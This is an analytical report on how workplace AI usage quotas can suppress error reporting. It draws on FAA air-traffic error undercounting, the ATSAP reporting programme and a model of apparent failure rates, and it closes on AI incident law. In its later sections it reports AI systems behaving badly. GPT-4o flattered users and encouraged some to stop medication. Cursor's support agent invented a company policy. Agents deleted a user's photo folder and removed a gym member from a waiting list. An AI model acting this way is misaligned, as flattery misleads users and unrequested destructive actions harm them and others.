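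### Dallas–Fort Worth blames the pilots

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control. When a controller let two aircraft get too close, the FAA called it an operational error. For planes approaching or leaving an airport, the minimum distance was usually three miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. At the radar facility that guides planes into and out of Dallas–Fort Worth, managers had been keeping some of these errors out of the official count.

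The transportation department's inspector general (DOT OIG) investigated the facility twice after whistleblowers complained. The first investigation, published in 2005, found that supervisors had for years accepted controllers' word on whether they had made an error, instead of replaying the radar and voice recordings. DOT OIG's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008) found that managers had since begun to investigate suspected errors but often recorded the wrong result. Between November 2005 and July 2007, they misclassified 62 events, blaming only the pilot for 39 and recording the other 23 as non-events. Fifteen of the 62 were serious errors by controllers.

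Some managers did this by choosing which radar data to use. Measurements from the facility's three radar sensors could differ by as much as 300 feet. Managers sometimes used a sensor that showed enough distance between the planes, even though the controller had been looking at data from another sensor, which often showed too little. At least three pilots received letters of warning or correction after events that managers had misclassified.

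The investigators also found that, from March to July 2007, 8 of Dallas–Fort Worth's 32 reports blaming pilots (25%) should have recorded a controller error, compared with 14 of 533 (about 3%) at other radar facilities. The Dallas–Fort Worth sample is small, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

DOT OIG found compelling evidence that the managers had acted intentionally but could not establish a motive. It found no evidence that performance pay had contributed. Pay rises depended on the whole FAA meeting at least 27 of 30 national targets, only one of which concerned operational errors, so one facility could hardly affect pay. Two managers said they believed it was their job to find a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller.

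People at the facility had other reasons to want a low count. The quality assurance manager, who helped decide whether an event was an error, worked for managers who benefited from low numbers and wrote his performance evaluation. In 2007 the facility won an FAA award based partly on its number of errors. The case is therefore strong evidence that the people who classify failures can remove them from the records, but only weak evidence that a reward led them to do it.

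### A promise not to punish

In July 2008 the FAA began introducing the Air Traffic Safety Action Program (ATSAP), which lets controllers report their own mistakes without facing discipline. The FAA modelled it on similar programmes at airlines. By the end of 2011 ATSAP had collected more than 41,000 reports, according to DOT OIG's *Long Term Success of ATSAP Will Require Improvements in Oversight* (2012).

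A controller files a report online and an analyst removes the controller's name. An FAA manager, a representative of the controllers' union and a member of the FAA's safety oversight service then review the report and must all agree on what to do. Once they accept a report, the FAA can't discipline the controller for the event, but the protection has limits.

| What the controller reports | How the programme treats it |
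|---|---|
| An honest mistake | No disciplinary action, though the reviewers can assign training and a local manager can coach the controller |
| A mistake that local managers don't seem to know about | The same protection, and the reviewers don't contact the facility |
| Gross negligence | The reviewers can reject the report, which removes the protection |
| A possible crime, drug or alcohol use, or deliberate falsification | The reviewers refer the case to another FAA office |
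| An accident, even a fatal one | The controller can still receive protection |

### How much of the increase was better reporting?

Reported operational errors rose by 53%, from 1,234 in fiscal year 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, as the last facilities joined ATSAP. The FAA said most of the rise came from better reporting. The Department of Transportation's inspector general disagreed, and *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) attributes part of the rise to a real increase in errors.

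The inspector general's best evidence came from the centres that guide planes at high altitude. These centres had detected errors automatically for years, so a change in controllers' willingness to report should have had little effect on their error counts, yet those counts rose by 39%. The inspector general also found that 147 of the additional errors were landings in southern California that the FAA had previously allowed under a waiver. When the FAA's oversight service withdrew the waiver, it reclassified those landings as errors.

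The last two columns of this table follow from the published counts.

| Source of reported errors | 2009 | 2010 | Increase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude centres with automatic detection | 353 | 489 | 136 | 39% |
| Reclassified landings in southern California | 0 | 147 | 147 | – |
| All other reported errors | 881 | 1,251 | 370 | 42% |
| Total | 1,234 | 1,887 | 653 | 53% |

Without the reclassified landings, reported errors at the other facilities rose by 42%, almost the same as at the centres with automatic detection. If greater honesty had caused most of the increase, reported errors should have risen much faster at facilities that relied on controllers to report themselves. The similar increases support the inspector general's view but don't prove it. Real errors may have grown at different rates in different places, and better replay tools and stricter checks on radio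 phrasing may also have raised the numbers.

However, the official count is a poor measure of what ATSAP achieved. About half of the programme's event reports concerned events that were missing from the FAA's official database when reviewers saw the reports. The programme received about 5,300 such reports in fiscal year 2011, compared with 1,895 official errors. Some described only potential problems, and several controllers may have reported the same event, so the reports don't amount to 5,300 unrecorded errors. Still, controllers were revealing many events that their managers probably didn't know about, and this information could reach the FAA's safety staff without raising the official count.

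### Does immunity weaken accountability?

The inspector general worried that controllers would see ATSAP as an amnesty. Reviewers had rejected only 8 of more than 28,000 event reports under the clause that covers gross negligence. They had accepted reports about controllers who fell asleep or watched videos on duty, which protected those controllers from discipline. The inspector general acknowledged that such cases were a very small share of the total.

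Immunity can also leave an unsafe controller without needed training. One trainee was responsible for a serious loss of separation between a small plane and a Boeing 737 only eight days after being certified to work a position alone. The trainee's manager asked for extra training, but the ATSAP reviewers refused because the trainee had no history of performance problems, although eight days had left little time for one to develop. In fiscal year 2011, reviewers assigned training after only 108 of about 8,500 event reports. Many controllers saw training as a punishment, and reviewers feared that assigning more of it would discourage reports.

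Confidentiality also made the reports less useful. Reviewers didn't verify events that local managers seemed not to know about, because asking questions would have exposed the controller who reported them. One manager who requested data on his own facility's errors received records with the times and working positions removed, and couldn't use them for any significant analysis.

The FAA replied that no other safety programme had identified and fixed more problems since 2008. Reviewers had asked for 79 corrective actions, and the FAA had fully completed 29 of them. In one case, controllers' reports about a shortened runway in Chicago led to a nationwide change in procedures. In *Increased ATSAP reporting marks giant step forward for safety*, the controllers' union, NATCA, agreed with the inspector general that a promise not to punish encourages reporting, but disputed some of his criticisms.

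The two sides also disagreed about accidents. The inspector general wanted to exclude them from the programme because investigators will examine an accident whether or not the controller reports it. The FAA thought controllers might be more candid in an ATSAP report than in an interview. The inspector general's argument seems stronger. Immunity is most valuable for a near miss that nobody else noticed, because a controller who fears punishment could keep quiet and the FAA might never hear about it. After an accident, immunity protects the controller but adds much less to what investigators would learn anyway.

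Air traffic controllers were supposed to report some events within 24 hours, but reviewers sometimes ignored the deadline to make the reporting programme more popular. A controller could then wait to see whether anyone had noticed a mistake and report it only if it seemed likely to be discovered.

### How an AI usage target differs

An injury bonus penalises the report itself. The worker with the sprained wrist loses $100 by reporting the injury, however carefully they work for the rest of the year. But an employee with a quota of 200 AI queries can report ten faults and still meet the quota. The quota discourages reporting only indirectly, because writing a report takes time, a manager may see it as resistance, or the employee may have to stop using the tool for some tasks and then miss the quota. If researchers have struggled to measure the direct effect of injury bonuses, they will probably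 find this indirect effect even harder to detect.

Most employees who report an AI failure are also reporting a tool's mistake rather than their own, which should make reporting easier. But an employee who has already sent the mistake to a client is in much the same position as an air traffic controller who let two planes get too close, and would benefit from the same promise of no punishment.

Some AI policies are closer to injury bonuses. naviHealth's 1% target penalised staff for departing from the algorithm, and a bonus for having few AI incidents would directly reward staff for not reporting them. Managers who are responsible for AI adoption and also decide whether AI caused an incident have a conflict of interest more like the one at Dallas–Fort Worth. The FAA dealt with that conflict in 2012 by moving investigations from more than 300 local facilities to three regional offices. But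 those offices had only 16 investigators in total, and managers at 15 of the 25 facilities that DOT OIG visited doubted that the offices had enough staff or local knowledge. A company's independent team for reviewing AI incidents could have the same problem if it leaves out people who understand the work.

A promise not to punish people for reporting AI failures wouldn't help an employee who keeps quiet to avoid missing a quota for AI use, but the employer could lower that employee's quota until someone fixes the fault.

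## What monitoring loses when reports fall and recorded use rises

A company can usually calculate an apparent failure rate for its AI assistant by dividing the number of error reports by the number of recorded uses. A usage target can lower this rate in two ways, because staff may report fewer errors and may also enter filler queries that add to the recorded uses. The rate could then fall even though the assistant fails as often as before.

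### The apparent failure rate

Suppose staff use an assistant 10,000 times in a month for real work, and it fails in 2% of those uses. They notice half the failures and report 40% of the ones they notice. The company then sets a usage target. Real use and the true failure rate stay the same, but staff now report 20% of the failures they notice, and filler makes up 31% of recorded use, as it did at MedTech under the 200-query quota.

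| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Real uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Filler uses | 0 | 4,493 |
| Failures in real work | 200 | 200 |
| Failures that staff notice | 100 | 100 |
| Error reports | 40 | 20 |
| Apparent failure rate | 0.40% | 0.14% |

The assistant appears to fail about a third as often as before, although it has not changed. The 31% comes from a real company, but the halving of reports is an assumption. Even if reports did not fall, filler would lower the rate to 0.28%.

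In general, the apparent rate is

*f* × *d* × *r* × (1 − *φ*),

where *f* is the true failure rate, *d* the share of failures that people notice, *r* the share of noticed failures that they report, and *φ* the filler share of recorded use. The formula assumes that nobody reports a failure in a filler query, which seems reasonable because nobody needed the answer.

Even before the target, the apparent rate was only a fifth of the true one. This matters little to a manager who compares one month with the next if that fraction stays constant, but the target changes it. An assistant whose true failure rate had fallen from 2% to about 0.7% would show the same apparent rate, 0.14%, if staff kept reporting as before and ran no filler.

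Removing the filler from the log would bring the rate back only to 0.20%. A random check of 1,000 real uses would show whether the assistant had improved enough to explain the lower rate. A reviewer who caught every failure would expect to find about 20 if nothing had changed and about seven if the assistant had improved that much. At five minutes per use, the check would take one person about two weeks.

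### When more users make up for fewer reports

Losing half the reports doesn't mean losing half the faults, because one report may be enough to reveal a fault that many people have noticed. Suppose *k* people notice the same fault and each of them reports it with probability *r*, whatever the others do. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *r*, so the chance that at least one person reports it is

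1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*.

| People who notice the fault | Chance of a report if each reports 40% of the time | Chance of a report if each reports 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 5 | 92% | 67% |
| 12 | 99.8% | 93% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% | 99% |

If five people notice a fault, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls from 92% to 67% when reporting halves. About 12 people would then have to notice the fault to bring the chance back to 92%. Someone will almost certainly report a fault that 20 people have noticed, even at the lower rate, so the drop in reporting mainly hides faults that few people encounter.

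This arithmetic supports wider adoption. At MedTech, the share of staff who had tried the assistant roughly quadrupled in the three months after the company set its quota. If real use also grew fourfold, a fault that five people would have noticed would now reach 20. Each person's chance of reporting it could then fall from 40% to 12% before the company became less likely to hear about it. New users also bring new kinds of work, and may find faults that earlier users could not have encountered. An employer that gets many more people to use a tool for real work could well learn more about common faults, even if each person reports less often.

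Filler doesn't contribute to this gain, so the employer has to look at the growth in real use, which may be much smaller than the growth in users. The formula also assumes that people decide independently whether to report, but colleagues often share a manager. Suppose staff in half of the departments report 40% of what they notice and staff in the other half report nothing, so the average is still 20%. If all five people who notice a fault work in the same department, the chance of a report is 46% rather than 67%, and it can't exceed 50% however many colleagues notice the fault. A fault in one department's specialised work is especially likely to stay hidden.

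Maintainers may also need more than one report before they act. If they wait for three, the chance of getting them from a group of five people falls from 32% to 6% when the reporting rate halves. At the lower rate, it takes ten people to bring the chance back to 32%.

Wider use also doesn't reduce the harm a fault does before anyone reports it. In the example above, users notice half of the failures and report 40% of those, so the first report arrives after five failures on average. If the reporting rate halves, the first report arrives after ten. With more users, that report comes sooner, but still only after ten failures. The extra failures may not matter if the assistant is formatting letters badly, but they do if it is getting drug doses wrong.

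### What users find that tests miss

Developers could rely less on users' reports if they could find faults before release, but ordinary testing may not be enough. An AI model's ability is "jagged" if it does one task well and fails at another that looks similar. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026), an economist at the University of Toronto, shows mathematically that users will run into the weak spots more often than an average test score suggests.

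Gans illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are tasks the AI can do correctly, and the planks between them are tasks where it has to guess from what it knows about nearby tasks. Guesses are riskier on longer planks. Half the planks are 2 metres long and half are 8, so an engineer who averages them gets 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on long planks, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

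In the full model, where the pylons stand at random intervals, the average gap that users meet is twice as long as the average gap on the bridge. A test with one question for each gap would therefore make the AI look better than users find it. Adding pylons shortens every gap, but users still spend most of their time crossing the longer ones.

The model is theoretical and contains no measurements of real assistants. It assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge, but real users may learn to bring the AI mostly tasks it does well. A developer could also remove much of the mismatch by drawing test questions from real work, but would still need someone who knows the work to identify the wrong answers.

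Gans also considers an employer that adopts an AI tool because of its benchmark scores. If the tool's quality falls within a certain range, it looks worth adopting on average, but relying on it without checking would do more harm than good. Gans expects workers to lose trust in such a tool after unexpected failures and to develop informal rules about which tasks are safe to use it for.

Those rules also keep people from learning when the assistant gets better at tasks they avoid giving it. Accountants who stopped using an assistant for tax tables last year won't discover that the latest version handles them well. A usage target might prompt them to try again, which is another argument for it. But employees can meet a quota of queries most easily with tasks the assistant already does well, or with filler. The employer would learn more by asking two or three accountants to retry the tax tables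 after each update and say what went wrong.

### Combining individual reports

A single report may describe a serious fault or a single bad answer, and the person who receives it often can't tell which. To distinguish the two, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that people who use an AI system, or whom it affects, report specific experiences to an administrator, who combines the reports over time and looks for patterns that call for action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

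Their main model is the US system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Researchers who later analysed the combined reports found that the increased risk appeared to be limited to younger men, a pattern that no single doctor's cases could have shown clearly.

The US consumer-finance regulator, by contrast, passes each complaint it receives to the bank concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted. A problem shared by many customers can continue even if each of them gets a reply.

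An employer could combine reports in the same way. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital system collects clinicians' feedback on an AI scribe, which writes notes of medical appointments. If many clinicians report that the scribe makes errors with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff and tell the company that makes the scribe.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that reports can be too few, too noisy or deliberately misleading, and that a developer may ignore them. They know of no such reporting mechanism in mainstream use for AI. They also ask whether different groups report at different rates. This matters particularly where only some staff have a usage target. Suppose the sales department has a target and reports 20% of the failures it notices, while the legal department has none and reports 40%. A fault that both departments notice equally often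 will look half as common in sales. An analyst who doesn't know that the reporting rates differ could conclude that the assistant suits sales work better.

The employer is well placed to collect the reports because it knows how staff use the tool and can change its instructions quickly. But the managers who would have to act on the reports may also have set the target. Publishing a running summary of the reports, an option the paper mentions, would make it harder for managers to ignore a pattern. It would also let employees who have found a fault learn that others have seen it too.

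### Failures that surface somewhere else

Reporting depends on someone noticing the failure first, and users often don't. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 publicly documented incidents in which AI systems failed the people who used or encountered them. In 152 of them (22%), nobody noticed an error before it affected other people or the system's later actions.

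One of these was an A$440,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote with the help of AI for an Australian government department. It contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors after publication. In another case, Lovable, a tool that builds software from a user's description, wrote an access check backwards, so it let in people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

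Sometimes the person who sees the output has no way of knowing it is wrong. When customers of Cursor, the coding-tool company, asked about trouble logging in, its AI support agent attributed the problem to a company policy that didn't exist. Cursor learned of the error through public complaints, and some customers reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. In another incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed a member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place. That member had never used the agent, and may not have known there was anything to report or anyone to report it to.

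Unnoticed failures should become more common as agents do more work between human checks. Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked an agent to tidy a desktop and couldn't see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs was gone. In the formula for the apparent failure rate, halving the share of failures people notice has the same effect as halving the share of noticed failures they report. A promise not to punish people for reporting helped air traffic controllers speak up, but it doesn't help when nobody has noticed the failure.

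Wang and colleagues point out that failures which organisations catch internally, or which nobody notices, rarely enter the public record. The 22% is therefore not an estimate of how often users miss errors. If a Deloitte employee had spotted the invented references before publication, there would have been no incident to count. The collection also can't show how well staff reporting works, because most of the cases where reporting succeeded are missing.

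### How users' approval outweighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o

Developers can also misread heavy use and favourable reactions. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The episode involved customers' reactions to a product rather than a target for staff, but OpenAI's account shows how a warning from a few people can conflict with good numbers.

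According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's automated evaluations of a model update generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. It had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and released it because of the positive signals from users.

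The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update, and it says such feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also use these ratings, along with usage patterns and users' preferences between answers. An update that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well on the test. This is consistent with Goodhart's law, although OpenAI believes several changes together caused the problem.

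The testers had reported their concerns, but OpenAI gave their warning too little weight. Willison said the company's biggest mistake in the episode was putting its automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of what the testers said. A manager who receives three complaints about an assistant that staff use 10,000 times a month must likewise decide how much weight to give the complaints.

The speed of the reversal also supports the argument that more users find more faults. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. With that many users, a problem can come to notice even if very few of them complain. If a million people notice a problem and one in 100,000 of them posts about it, there will be about ten posts. Dai and colleagues note that users shared examples on Twitter, including some in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop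 taking their medication. Likes and reposts were a rough way of combining the reports.

Less visible problems didn't get such a quick response. At about the same time, Reddit users described relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Dai and colleagues found no comparable public explanation from OpenAI. They suggest that this problem was harder to fix than one bad update, and that individual Reddit stories were less convincing evidence of a general pattern. A fault that severely affects a few people over several weeks is much harder to detect than one anybody can reproduce in a minute.

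OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test updates early and give direct feedback. An employer could likewise let a specific, credible complaint delay the rollout of its own AI tools, however high the usage figures are.

### Legal duties that begin when someone notices

Laws on AI incidents usually set deadlines that start when a company learns of the incident. The European Union's AI Act has the most relevant rules for employers. In the version published in 2024, a deployer of a "high-risk" system must monitor it according to the instructions of the provider (roughly, the developer). If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The provider must collect and analyse data on how the system performs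 in use, including data from deployers. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days after it or the deployer learns of them.

These duties rely on feedback that a usage target might reduce. If a recruiter notices that an AI system is rejecting qualified applicants and tells nobody, the employer may have nothing to pass on, and the provider has one less sign of a problem. Most errors that office workers encounter would not count as serious incidents in the legal sense, which involve harm such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

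Many of the Act's duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the obligations for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those used in hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard, on quality management, came out that month and that the others were still in development.

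The amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains the deployer's duty to monitor. The rules on providers' monitoring and incident reports are in a different chapter, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that obligations the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. But those rules concern high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the provisions that define which systems are high-risk, so these rules will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

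The Act already requires providers and deployers to support the AI literacy of their staff, according to Data Protection Report. An employer could use literacy training to show staff what an AI failure looks like in their own work and where to report it. Ordinary coding assistants and office chatbots usually fall outside the high-risk category, so the literacy duty may be the Act's most useful requirement for most employers with usage targets.

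The American state laws cover a much narrower set of events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a limit of 72 hours. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. An assistant that misreads dates in contracts falls far below this threshold, and neither law requires a company that only buys the assistant to report anything.

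SB 53's whistleblower protections are also narrow, covering only employees of advanced-model developers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They don't cover an engineer at Coinbase who criticises Cursor, or a salesperson at a developer who notices a dangerous fault. The RAISE Act appears to have no whistleblower provisions of its own, so employees must rely on New York's general labour law. General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct or a danger to the public. An employee who reports that the company's AI assistant is often wrong may be reporting neither, and would then depend on the employer's policy for protection.
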